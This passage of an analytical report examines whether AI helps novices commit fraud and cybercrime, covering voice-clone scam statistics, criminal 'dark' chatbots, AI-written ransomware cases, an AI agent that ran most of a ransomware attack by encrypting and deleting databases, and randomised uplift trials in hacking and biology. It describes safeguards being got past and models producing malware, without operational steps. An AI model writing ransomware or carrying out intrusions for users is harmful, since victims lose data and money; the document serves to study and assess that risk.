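The FBI and many others think the AI figures are too low because victims often do not know that AI was involved. The experiments support this view, since people often failed to recognise artificial voices. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that the FBI labelled a complaint as AI-related only when the person complaining had mentioned AI.

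The FBI's own argument is weaker. The agency compares the $632 million of AI-related investment losses with the total of more than $8 billion, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The same gap would exist if most of those frauds did not use AI.

Victims can also mistake a human voice for AI. Most of Bhatti and colleagues' listeners took five of the eight human recordings for AI, and someone deceived by a human impersonator may assume, after reading about clones, that they heard one. Other complaints might mention AI because the fraudster was selling a fake AI investment product. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America estimates AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure. The Federation's estimate for all online crime is also about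 seven times the FBI's total, so the Federation seems to have adjusted for victims who never complained, but not for those who failed to notice AI.

Even a drastic correction would leave the total for distress calls fairly small. If the $5 million covers only calls that victims attributed to AI, and only one loss in a hundred received that label, the true figure would be $500 million. That is a lot of money, but less than Americans reported losing to people posing as government officials. The FBI's wording could also mean that the $5 million covers all distress calls, in which case it already includes losses from clones that victims didn't notice.

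Victims of fake distress calls also have a particular reason to suspect AI. Once they learn that their grandson was at home all along, they have to explain why they heard his voice. Someone who lost money to a fake investment adviser may never wonder whether a person or a program wrote the messages.

Undercounting is therefore unlikely to be the main reason these losses are small. A better explanation is that the voice was seldom the hard part. Criminals made distress calls long before cloning existed, relying on tears, a poor line and panic. A clone makes such a call more convincing, but however easy cloning becomes, the caller must still find a recording of the right person and the phone number of a relative who has money for each new victim. The caller must then keep the relative from checking the story and move the money before a bank can stop it.

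Frauds against companies are a useful comparison because one success can bring in enough money to justify extensive preparation. The 135 AI-related cases of business email compromise cost an average of about $224,000 each, compared with $123,000 for all cases of business email compromise. AI may help criminals obtain larger sums, or companies may investigate their largest losses more thoroughly and so discover AI more often. Only about one in 180 complaints about business email compromise was AI-related.

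The case against a large effect is weaker for AI in general than for cloned voices. Persuasion is a bottleneck partly because it takes many hours of conversation. The FBI describes cryptocurrency investment frauds as largely the work of organised groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the scams. A program that can hold those conversations would relieve a shortage of labour. Bhatti and colleagues cite an experiment in which an automated telephone system, combining a language model with a synthetic voice, persuaded a substantial share of people to give away sensitive information. Such a system would help a fraudster with persuasion, which a cloned voice alone does not, but the fraudster would still have to turn the information into money.

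Nobody knows how many beginners have taken up this kind of crime. The FBI records victims' losses but not offenders' skill, so its figures don't distinguish a first-time fraudster from a practised gang that has added a clone to an old routine. The count began in 2025, so there is also no earlier figure for comparison. If losses from distress calls now grow much faster than losses from other telephone scams, that would be the first good evidence that the difficulty of imitating a voice had kept people from attempting this fraud.

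## Malware kits: from buying a tool to asking for one

Malware is software that damages a computer, spies on it or gives an outsider control of it. People who could not write malware have long been able to buy it, so AI may have changed less for them than for people who wanted to make and sell it.

Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so an attacker can demand money for the key, falls somewhere between fake images and voice fraud. The attacker has to get into a network and collect a payment, and either step can fail. But encrypting the files does harm even if nobody pays.

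### What came with a rented kit

Some sellers offered a finished program for a single payment. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compares AI services with a conventional worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that cost $399 on underground forums. Customers who rented usually got more help, as LabHost's subscribers did.

Rented ransomware appeared in 2016 and made up most of the market by 2019, according to *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* (2026), an assessment by the security company ZeroFox. The group that owns the software lets "affiliates" use it and usually takes a share of each ransom, so a newcomer needs little money to start. The group also gives advice and runs services that the affiliate would struggle to set up alone. In a 2021 case that the US Department of Justice prosecuted, the administrators of one scheme encouraged a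 participant to target companies with more than $200 million in annual revenue. They also ran the websites where the group threatened to publish stolen data.

ZeroFox believes that even with this help, low-skilled affiliates often got into a network but could not turn that access into a ransom, or gave up partway. It describes a typical affiliate as competent at one or two stages of an intrusion and dependent on written instructions or other members for the rest. If ZeroFox is right, people who could carry an intrusion through to the end were scarcer than ransomware before AI.

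### The criminal chatbots of 2023

The first AI products for criminals were marketed mainly for writing code. Lin and colleagues searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums, dated from November 2022 to October 2023. They found 14 paid services, the earliest appearing in April 2023. They also found 198 free chatbots that people had set up for malicious purposes on two mainstream websites that host custom chatbots.

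Most of these products were wrappers around ordinary models. The researchers obtained nine of the 14 paid services and identified the model behind seven of them. Six ran on OpenAI models and one on an open-weight model. When OpenAI retired two older models in January 2024, three of the services stopped working. This helps explain why forum members were often disappointed with "dark" chatbots.

Three services took the researchers' payment and never gave them access. One of them had collected $28,325 in less than two months, which Lin and colleagues present as a sign of how lucrative the business was. The payments show that criminals wanted such a tool, but they are poor evidence that it was any good, since other customers also complained that they had received nothing.

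The researchers tested the nine services with 31 requests taken from the sellers' own advertisements, making each request three times. They measured how often each service's answers contained code that compiled, meaning the computer accepted it as a valid program. The rate ranged from 5 to 67 per cent, and only four services exceeded half. More expensive services did not reliably produce better code.

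A program can compile and still not do what its user wants. Two security professionals examined 30 samples that had compiled and escaped detection by virus scanners, and found that 26 were malicious. The services did much worse when the researchers asked for programs to attack two specific flaws in real software. The services produced 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Eight of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw. The researchers then ran these 22 programs and 17 similar ones against a deliberately vulnerable practice system, and seven of the 39 succeeded.

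The chatbots' phishing messages were also unimpressive. In a survey, 83 participants recognised 78 per cent of the chatbots' emails as phishing, compared with 69 per cent of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The survey tested only the emails' content because it left out senders' addresses, which often reveal that a real email is phishing.

Lin and colleagues write that these services let people with limited technical skills produce complicated attacks. Their experiments did not test this, because experts requested, ran and judged the code. A beginner would have had to work out which programs were faulty and how to fix them. But the experiments used models from 2023, and today's models write far more reliable code.

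The researchers also call the chatbots a cheaper option than conventional malware, because they cost between $5 and $199 a month. That comparison is too favorable to the chatbots, because the $399 worm was a finished program, while subscribers paid for attempts at writing one. Three months of the most expensive service would also have cost $597.

### A conviction in Japan

In March 2023, before any of the paid services had appeared, a man in Kawasaki used ordinary chatbots to make a ransomware-like virus. Police arrested him in May 2024, when he was 25 and unemployed. They believe he assembled the program on his home computer and smartphone from several AI systems' answers, according to The Star's *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024). He said it took him less than six hours and that he had wanted to make money, according to Protos' *Japanese man sentenced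 to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI*.

The Tokyo District Court convicted him that October. The blog post *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (Dissent, 2024) relays Japanese reports that he received a three-year prison sentence, suspended for four years, and was the first person in Japan convicted of a crime involving generative AI.

This case shows that the safeguards of early 2023 did not stop a determined user from getting help with writing ransomware. People often cite it as a case of someone with no training doing so. The defendant may have had none, but being unemployed does not show that he couldn't program. The six-hour figure is his own estimate. The court convicted him of creating the virus, not of extorting anyone with it, so the verdict does not establish how well it would have worked against a real victim.

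### The seller who could not build his own product

Investigators had much better evidence of skill in a case that Anthropic (2025) described that August. A criminal based in the United Kingdom had developed ransomware with Claude and had been selling it on dark-web forums since at least January 2025. Anthropic could see the seller's requests to Claude and concluded that the seller appeared unable to write or repair the most important parts, including the encryption, without the model. The seller claimed that the products were only for education and research but advertised them to criminals.

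The table compares the seller's prices with those that Lin and colleagues and ZeroFox recorded for other products.

| Product | Price | What the buyer received |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional worm | $399 | A finished program |
| Criminal chatbots, 2023 | $5 to $199 a month | Code and text on request |
| AI-written ransomware, 2025 | $400 | The ransomware alone |
| AI-written ransomware, 2025 | $800 | A full kit with a control panel |
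| AI-written ransomware, 2025 | $1,200 | A tool for hiding programs from antivirus software |
| Criminal chatbots, 2026 | About $50 a month to $220 for lifetime access | Code and text on request |

The cheapest AI-written ransomware cost a dollar more than the conventional worm. The products are too different for a close price comparison, but nothing here suggests that AI had made finished malware cheap for buyers. Sellers gained, because they could enter the trade without learning it. Builders of nudification apps probably also gained more than their customers.

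Anthropic writes that the seller was "successfully marketing" the ransomware, but gives no number of buyers or victims. It rated the software as capable based on its own analysis of the code, which doesn't show whether anyone earned a ransom with it. Criminals have long copied and repackaged one another's tools. The seller could have done the same with somebody else's ransomware before AI existed, but Claude enabled this person to offer something new.

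The same account describes a Russian-speaking developer who understood the inner workings of Windows well but relied heavily on Claude to write malware. Samples of the malware appeared on a public virus-scanning website within two hours of Claude producing them, submitted from Russia, the United Kingdom and Ukraine. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the developer may have been using it against real targets. The signs of actual use are stronger for this developer, who mostly saved time by using Claude, than for the seller, who would have had no product without it.

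### An intruder with 600 firewalls

Neither of these cases involved a documented break-in. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a post on the security blog of Amazon's cloud business, describes how a Russian-speaking individual or small group with limited skill used AI to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. These firewalls, which guard a network's connection to the internet, had weak passwords and required no second proof of identity.

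The intruder's actions after getting in are stronger evidence of uplift than the number of devices, because criminals could automate password guessing long before AI. The number of devices also overstates the number of victims, because some organisations owned more than one. At several organisations, the intruder stole the complete database of users' credentials and then targeted the backups, which attackers often do before they deploy ransomware. At least two commercial AI services had supplied the plans, the commands and a large collection of custom software. AWS estimates that an operation of this size would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team.

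The intruder largely failed at anything beyond the simplest attacks. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but when a network did not match the plan, the intruder could not work out what had gone wrong or improvise, and moved on to an easier target. AWS does not report any ransom demands.

AWS rates the intruder's own ability as low to medium. Someone at that level can already run standard hacking tools, so the intruder was not a complete beginner. In this case, AI helped a weak attacker reach many poorly defended networks but was little help against well-defended ones.

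### JADEPUFFER: what the agent did

The intruder in the Amazon case still had to carry out the AI's plans, but in late June 2026 an AI agent carried out most of an attack itself. On 1 July, Michael Clark of the security company Sysdig described the attack as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model drove from start to finish. Sysdig named the operator JADEPUFFER, though many news reports use the name for the agent.

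Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER* that the agent entered a server that had been missing an available security update for more than a year. It collected passwords and other credentials there, then moved on to its real target, a separate server that held a company's databases. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals and left a ransom note, then deleted entire databases.

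Clark infers from the agent's behavior that a model was in control. The agent sent more than 600 separate pieces of code, many with comments explaining in ordinary English why it was taking each step, which people rarely write in throwaway code. After one failed login, it sent a fix for the specific cause within 31 seconds. An attacker using a fixed script could have responded as quickly, but probably couldn't have identified the cause.

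The agent used only known techniques, but it connected them and recovered from errors, which many affiliates of ransomware groups could not do alone.

### The human part

People were more involved in the attack than early coverage suggested. The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) reported that there had been "no human at the keyboard". On 6 July Clark clarified in an interview for CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* (2026) that a person had chosen the victim, set up the servers behind the operation and directed the agent at its target. The agent also logged in to the database server with administrator credentials that it had not found during the attack, which suggests that someone had obtained them in an earlier break-in.

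These are substantial contributions. The administrators of rented ransomware used to advise affiliates on whom to attack, and affiliates without access to a target's network had to find or buy it. The agent did the technical work between those preparations and the ransom note.

Clark nevertheless concludes that ransomware no longer requires great skill, and that anyone who can afford to run an agent can now attempt it. However, the operator's ability is unknown. Scholes's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) reports that Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, thought the operator looked like an amateur. The security company NCC Group suggested that somebody may have been testing the idea and not seriously trying to make money (Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026)).

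### Why paying would not have helped

Both interpretations rest largely on the operation's biggest mistake. The agent encrypted the files with a random key, displayed the key once, and neither saved it nor sent it to anyone, so the attacker had no key to sell. Even a working key would have restored only the configuration items, because the agent had deleted the other databases instead of encrypting them. According to a comment in its code, the agent had already copied that data to another server, but Clark found no evidence that it had.

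The ransom payment might have gone to a stranger. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a well-known example from technical documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address also works and has received about 46 bitcoin over the years, and Clark could not determine whether the operator controlled it. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* treats reproduction from training data as the likely explanation.

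AI-assisted ransomware had failed in similar ways before. ZeroFox describes FunkSec, a group of apparently inexperienced criminals who used AI to help write their software and claimed more than 85 victims in December 2024. They handled their encryption keys so carelessly that an antivirus company could publish a free tool for recovering the files. In 2026, an error that AI had introduced reportedly made another group's encryption impossible to reverse. Established groups avoid such faults because victims pay only if they believe they will get their data back.

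FunkSec's mistake let victims recover their files without paying, but JADEPUFFER's victim lost data permanently, and the attacker had no key to offer in return for payment. An unskilled person with an agent may therefore be able to do serious damage well before they can run a profitable extortion business. In sabotage, as with fake nudes, producing the output is enough to cause the harm.

The operator soon corrected the mistake. Seventeen days later, the agent returned to the first server with new ransomware that preserved the key and was designed to encrypt AI models and their training data. NCC Group estimates that rebuilding one such model could cost a company between $75,000 and $500,000. ZeroFox thinks the operator either already had the ransomware or developed it quickly with the help of agents. The first explanation would suggest that the operator was less of an amateur than they seemed,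 while the second would mean that agents can also help beginners learn faster.

### Free tools in the autumn of 2026

As of August 2026, ZeroFox had not seen a packaged attack agent for sale on any criminal market it could reach. Sellers offered chatbots and stolen access to commercial models, but no finished product that could carry out an intrusion. ZeroFox suspected that the people who could build one were keeping it for themselves.

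By November, attackers were using an agent they did not have to buy from a criminal. The FBI reported that hackers were using ARTEX to break into networks in under three hours, according to TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026). ARTEX is one of a growing number of open-source tools that security teams use to test their own defences. ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) describes it as automating hacking even for people with minimal computer skills. A tool like this could remove the need for a kit seller. But the three-hour figure measures speed, and the attackers achieving it may be experienced.

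Costs have also fallen. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reported in October that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used agents to break into more than 100 company websites for $50, or less than 50 cents each. ("Script kiddie" is an old insult for a beginner who runs other people's tools.) The low cost makes it easier for anyone to try many targets, but it is not evidence of how much the hacker knew.

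### How much the cases establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that something is possible. These cases show that a person who apparently could not write ransomware has produced and advertised it, that a weak attacker has entered hundreds of devices, and that an agent has carried out most of an extortion attempt. They cannot show how often beginners succeed, because nobody knows how many tried. The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied do not establish that rate either.

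The public cases are also unusual. Amazon learned so much about its intruder because the intruder had left plans and stolen data unprotected on a public server. ZeroFox expects clumsy attackers to be exposed more often than disciplined groups, which have reason to keep their agents secret. The published cases may therefore understate what the best criminals can do with AI. They may also overstate what a typical beginner can do, since beginners who try a chatbot and give up are rarely noticed.

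Most of the evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Sysdig sells products that detect attacks like JADEPUFFER's, and The Decoder noted that neither the victim nor the police nor another security company had independently confirmed Sysdig's account. The Amazon post ends by recommending Amazon's own security services. Anthropic reported abuse of its own product, which is awkward but also advertises how capable the model is and how closely the company watches for misuse. Only the Japanese case went through a criminal court, and it offers the least detail about how much AI added to the person's abilities.

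Expel and ZeroFox also sell security services, but both played down parts of the JADEPUFFER story, so commercial interest does not always lead to exaggeration. ZeroFox traced the claims about established ransomware groups adopting AI agents back to marketing material, and advised its clients to disregard those claims. The specific observations, such as the lost key and the intruder's failed attacks, are more reliable than the broad conclusions because they make the attackers look less formidable than the headlines did.

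If AI were producing many competent new extortionists, the number of victims should eventually rise. NCC Group counted 894 organisations that ransomware groups listed as victims in July 2026, 22 per cent more than in June and the highest monthly total of the year so far. One month's increase could have many causes, and the count does not separate new attackers from established ones. It could also miss the least skilled attackers, who may destroy a company's data without running a website that lists victims.

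## What controlled experiments with novices found

In an experiment, researchers can count the beginners who fail as well as those who succeed, which they cannot do from published cases of AI-assisted crime. Several research groups have run such experiments in computer security and biology, with participants who had little or no training. AI made little measurable difference in two of the main trials and a large difference in another. The tasks and the AI that participants used varied greatly between trials.

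### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups. One group can use AI. The control group attempts the same task with ordinary internet access, but with AI tools blocked or forbidden. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in talent, patience and prior knowledge, so if the AI group does better by more than luck could explain, AI is the likely cause. Observing criminals who already use AI cannot establish that AI made them more effective, because they may have been more capable or determined to begin with.

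The method comes from medicine and does not transfer perfectly to studies of AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience of running such trials. A drug trial can give the control group a dummy pill, but people always know whether they have a chatbot, and their expectations may affect how hard they try. Control participants may also secretly use AI, and the AI may change during the study because companies update their models without announcing it. One interviewee noticed that a model was refusing far more requests than it had when the team began designing its experiment.

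Researchers also have to narrow the task to make it testable, so AI that gives no help with the one route to a harm they test may still help with another. Because researchers cannot recruit real criminals, they rely on students and professionals, whose motives differ.

"Novice" also needs defining. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied planning for four kinds of weapon. For three of them, they set both a minimum and a maximum level of education, which excluded complete beginners as well as experts. They measured separately how much AI helped people write a plan from scratch and how much it helped them improve an existing one. They confirmed a material gain for only one of the four kinds of weapon, so results can differ even between closely related tasks.

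### RAND's trial with chatbots

The trial most relevant to malware and hacking is the one RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people three exercises, on network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Each exercise was a chain of questions that led through a complete attack. Half the participants could use AI, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two of Anthropic's Claude models. They used the models as chatbots and had eight hours.

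AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed an attack, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. On the easiest exercise, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants, some of whom had a background in security. Almost nobody finished the harder exercises, with or without AI.

A trial of this size cannot measure an 18-point gain precisely. If, to use invented numbers, each group had 40 novices, and 16 finished without AI and 23 with it, the gain would be 17.5 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 39. The researchers would need about 120 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 17.5 points. The gap between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors of two estimates.

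Chatbots may therefore have helped novices, but the trial is evidence against a very large effect, at least for these exercises. If chatbots had enabled most novices to finish the harder exercises, a trial with 157 participants would easily have been large enough to detect it.

Aguirre and colleagues also found that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither result was statistically significant. These figures cover only people who finished, so those who had AI and those who didn't may no longer be alike. If AI enabled some slower people to finish, the comparison would understate the time it saved.

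### Help at the start

Novices gained most on the first questions of each exercise. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which would improve performance throughout. They suggest that AI gave novices some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue.

Help of this kind can get many more people past the first step of an attack without many more completing it. In a hypothetical example, a novice has a 30 per cent chance of passing the first step, 50 per cent the second and 10 per cent the third, or 1.5 per cent overall. If AI raises the first figure to 90 per cent, three times as many people reach the second step, but only 4.5 per cent finish. A trial with 40 people in each group would almost certainly be too small to detect that three-point increase. The increase could still matter if a very large number of people tried, and RAND advises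 companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

Security competitions provide some support for the onboarding explanation. In a "capture the flag" contest, players break into practice systems or solve puzzles to find a hidden piece of text that proves they succeeded. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one student through nearly a year of such challenges. With an AI agent, the student solved four of five tasks from an Austrian national competition. The student had felt unable to start without guidance, and found the agent most useful for suggesting approaches and putting them in order.

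The student was not a typical beginner, having about six years of experience in computer operations and engineering, and was also one of the paper's two authors. The only comparison was a survey of 29 people who had attempted the same challenges, with no similar participant working without AI. The student was not especially fast, taking seven hours on one task that took the surveyed competitors less than two on average.

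*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes a similar case. A player stuck on an unfamiliar problem asked an AI assistant for help, and it identified the type of problem and suggested a general approach but did not give the answer. According to the paper, this kept the player working long enough to learn something. In both cases, AI helped most when a beginner might otherwise have given up.

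### When the person is the bottleneck

A larger study, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026), examined how competitors used AI help. The researchers ran a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges and studied 41 of the 95 competitors. Of those 41, 22 described themselves as novices or as having no expertise. All 41 could use an AI assistant, and the researchers read the 2,299 messages in their conversations with it.

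Teams' poor instructions to the assistant held them back more often than weaknesses in the models' reasoning did. Novices tended to leave out technical details that the assistant needed, and some repeated the same question in the hope of a better answer. As the contest went on, many teams stopped working through problems with the assistant and gave it whole tasks instead. Some beginners did better by asking it to explain unfamiliar ideas, which helped them solve challenges they could not otherwise have approached.

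Tang and colleagues found that people with little security expertise but a lot of AI expertise achieved competitive scores. The researchers measured AI expertise by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, so the "AI experts" also had practice at this kind of puzzle. Their scores therefore don't establish that skill with AI can replace skill in security. The study also had no random assignment and no group without AI, so it can't show how much the assistant raised anyone's score.

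The researchers gave the same challenges to AI agents that chose their own next steps. They tried 12 combinations of agent software and model. The best scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost $96.32 to run. Picking the best of 12 afterward somewhat overstates how well the agents would do for a novice, who would not know in advance which to choose. Even so, advanced agents beat most of the human teams, and nobody wrote them expert instructions for each step.

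Hughes and colleagues found that beginners on the cybercrime forums they studied also struggled to correct chatbots' code. An agent does much of that correction itself, so a trial with chatbots may be a poor measure of what a novice could do with an agent.

### RAND's retest with agents

Sperisen and colleagues at RAND repeated the exercises with newer AI, running Claude Code with two models available in April 2026, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each exercise in under an hour, including those that almost no participant had finished in eight hours. All the exercises together cost less than $20. The researchers gave the agent instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and intervened only in minor ways, to get around frozen programs.

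They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code now has access to hacking abilities that non-experts could not get in 2025. They also think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon.

The retest strongly supports the claim that an agent can do the technical work. It had no novices, control group or random assignment, so it is not a second uplift trial. RAND's researchers operated the agent, and they already knew that each exercise had a solution. They infer that a beginner would get the same result, but a beginner might miss that a program had frozen, interfere with an approach that was working, or stop too early.

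That inference is still fairly strong, since the instructions were simple and the agent needed little supervision. It is weaker for a real crime, because an exercise comes with a target and a clear definition of success, whereas JADEPUFFER's operator had to find a victim first.

The practice systems also had no defenders to watch for an intruder, close accounts or disconnect machines. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge this and call for future tests with defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. They also note that AI may be helping defenders, which tests of attackers alone don't measure. An agent that can defeat a passive practice system might still fail against a better-defended network, and the intruder whom Amazon tracked mostly failed against such networks.

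In at least one of the agent's runs, the model found and used progress that a different model had left on the target, which saved time and money. The researchers treat this as a finding about real attacks, because a half-repaired system could help the next intruder in the same way. It also means that the times and costs may be a little lower than if every attempt had started on a fresh system.

The first RAND study gave people chatbots from 2025, while the second let agents from 2026 work almost alone, so we can't tell from comparing them how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from taking the novice out of the process. A trial that gave agents to some novices and only ordinary internet access to others would be a much better test of uplift.

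### Biology in the laboratory and on a screen

Two biology trials published in February 2026 had very different results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested people doing physical laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) gave people questions and programming tasks to do on a computer.

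| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Who counted as a novice | No more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience | Little or no experience of complex biological experiments |
| How people got AI | Random assignment to one group for the whole study | 10 people alternated between AI and no AI; 47 worked under one condition |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
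| Main measure | Completing a sequence of laboratory tasks | Accuracy of answers |
| Result without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Result with AI | 5.2% | Over 17% |

The laboratory trial was unusually careful. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, so they could not pick a more favourable one later. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. AI tools were blocked on the control group's computers and on the network, and only four of the 76 people in that group later admitted to using AI occasionally.

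However, the trial's main result rests on only nine people succeeding, four with AI and five without. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without, and outside forecasters had also expected far more people to finish. Because so few did, the effect of AI could plausibly be anything from cutting the chance of success to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be to multiplying it by 2.6. The trial found no gain on its main measure, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

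Other measures weakly suggest such a gain. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, which resembles the early progress of RAND's novices. Combining results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not have helped. They devised that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

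In the computer-based study, Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a range of 2.63 to 6.87, but they describe that range as belonging to an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a rise in accuracy from about 5 to just over 17 per cent multiplies the odds by about four but accuracy by about three and a half. The gain is large either way, although novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

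Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had ample time, so this does not show that AI turned beginners into experts. AI did not help on one exercise. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper for it, and they suspect that much of AI's usual benefit comes from finding such material. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result less reliable.

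The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a similar advantage in written work. The odds that a non-expert would write a feasible laboratory plan were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone. Writing a feasible plan doesn't show that a person can carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reserves the term "real uplift" for cases where AI enables an untrained person to perform a complex technical task competently.

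The most likely lesson is that AI helps novices much more with work done entirely on a screen than with work that also depends on manual skill and observation. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. But the two trials also differed in participants, tasks and measures of success, so their results do not prove that physical work made the difference. Some of the laboratory failures were not caused by a lack of manual skill, because the models often recommended the wrong materials for one task.

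For most narrow harmful applications, the screen result is more relevant, because making a fake nude, a cloned voice or ransomware doesn't require learning a physical procedure. But none of these experiments tested the later stages of fraud and extortion.

### Sample size, motivation, training and refusals

The studies that Paskov and colleagues' interviewees discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Small trials are especially unreliable when most people fail. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a hypothetical planning exercise in which ten novices used a new model called Beam and ten used an existing one, Kimi K3. The average scores were 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but only three people scored above zero, one with Beam and two with Kimi K3. The exercise also compared two AI models, so it can't show how much either helps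 someone who would otherwise have only the internet.

Many researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a limit of 0.5 per cent for new claims about cause and effect. The stricter limit would reduce false positives, but trials would need to be even larger to detect a real gain. An average may also be the wrong measure for a rare and serious harm, because a few successful people could do most of the damage.

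Pay and motivation varied widely. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study's protocol. Zhang and colleagues paid an hourly wage to most of the people who did their written tasks, with no reward for correct answers. Tang and colleagues paid contestants $10 to take part in the study, but the contestants also wanted to win the contest. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives may have a dramatic effect on performance. A determined offender might work harder than these participants, so the studies could understate what such a person can achieve. They could also overstate what an idle or impulsive offender can achieve, because that person might give up long before someone paid to stay.

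Participants' ability to use AI also matters. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected someone who had never used AI to gain little from it at first, but thought they might succeed after six months of practice. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training before dividing them into groups, but 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded a picture for it to analyse. Heavier users were no more likely to succeed at the task for which the researchers checked this. AI users found it less helpful as the weeks passed, while people in the control group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

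More practice might therefore improve novices' results. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. Similarly, agents outscored most human teams in the security contest. In both settings, users failed to draw on some of the models' ability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that novices sometimes trusted the models too little, but more trust would help only on tasks where the models are usually right.

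Refusals also differed between the studies. In RAND's trial, half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40 per cent of those people, or about one in five of all AI users, needed three or more follow-up messages. RAND says that this reduced their efficiency, so weaker safeguards might have produced somewhat more uplift. Hong and colleagues used models without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests, so refusals are unlikely to explain their result. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6 per cent of people with AI gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards, though some of them may have met a refusal and not mentioned it.

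### How quickly the results go out of date

RAND's first trial was out of date by the time RAND published the results on 28 May 2026. The last participants had finished in January, and agents available in April could solve every exercise. RAND published the retest on 25 June.

The UK AI Security Institute has measured this pace by estimating how long a human expert would need for the longest security tasks that a model can complete half the time without help. The figure rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. The agents in RAND's retest were about eight months newer than the newest chatbots in its trial, a gap of roughly one doubling. Models could therefore already do fairly long tasks alone when RAND's participants were struggling with chatbots, which suggests that the switch to agents explains a good part of the difference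 between the two studies, though RAND did not test that directly.

The amount of computing that testers allow also affects the result. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, researchers ran seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. Each time they multiplied the computing allowed per attempt by the same factor, performance rose by a roughly constant amount, with no levelling off. A model that fails a test on a small computing budget may therefore pass it on a larger one, even if the user is no more skilled.

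Trials with people cannot keep up with these changes, because each new model requires new participants. Retesting an agent is cheap (RAND's bill was less than $20). Evaluators may therefore be tempted to test only the agents, but these tests don't show what a novice would do with one. RAND recommends that security testing routinely include studies of people working with AI.

Findings of little or no uplift go out of date faster than findings of large uplift, because newer systems might help novices complete an attack even if chatbots from 2025 did not. Help from an older model usually remains available unless the provider withdraws the model or strengthens its safeguards. The fourfold gain in the odds of a correct answer is therefore better evidence about today's AI than the lack of a gain in the laboratory or in RAND's first trial.

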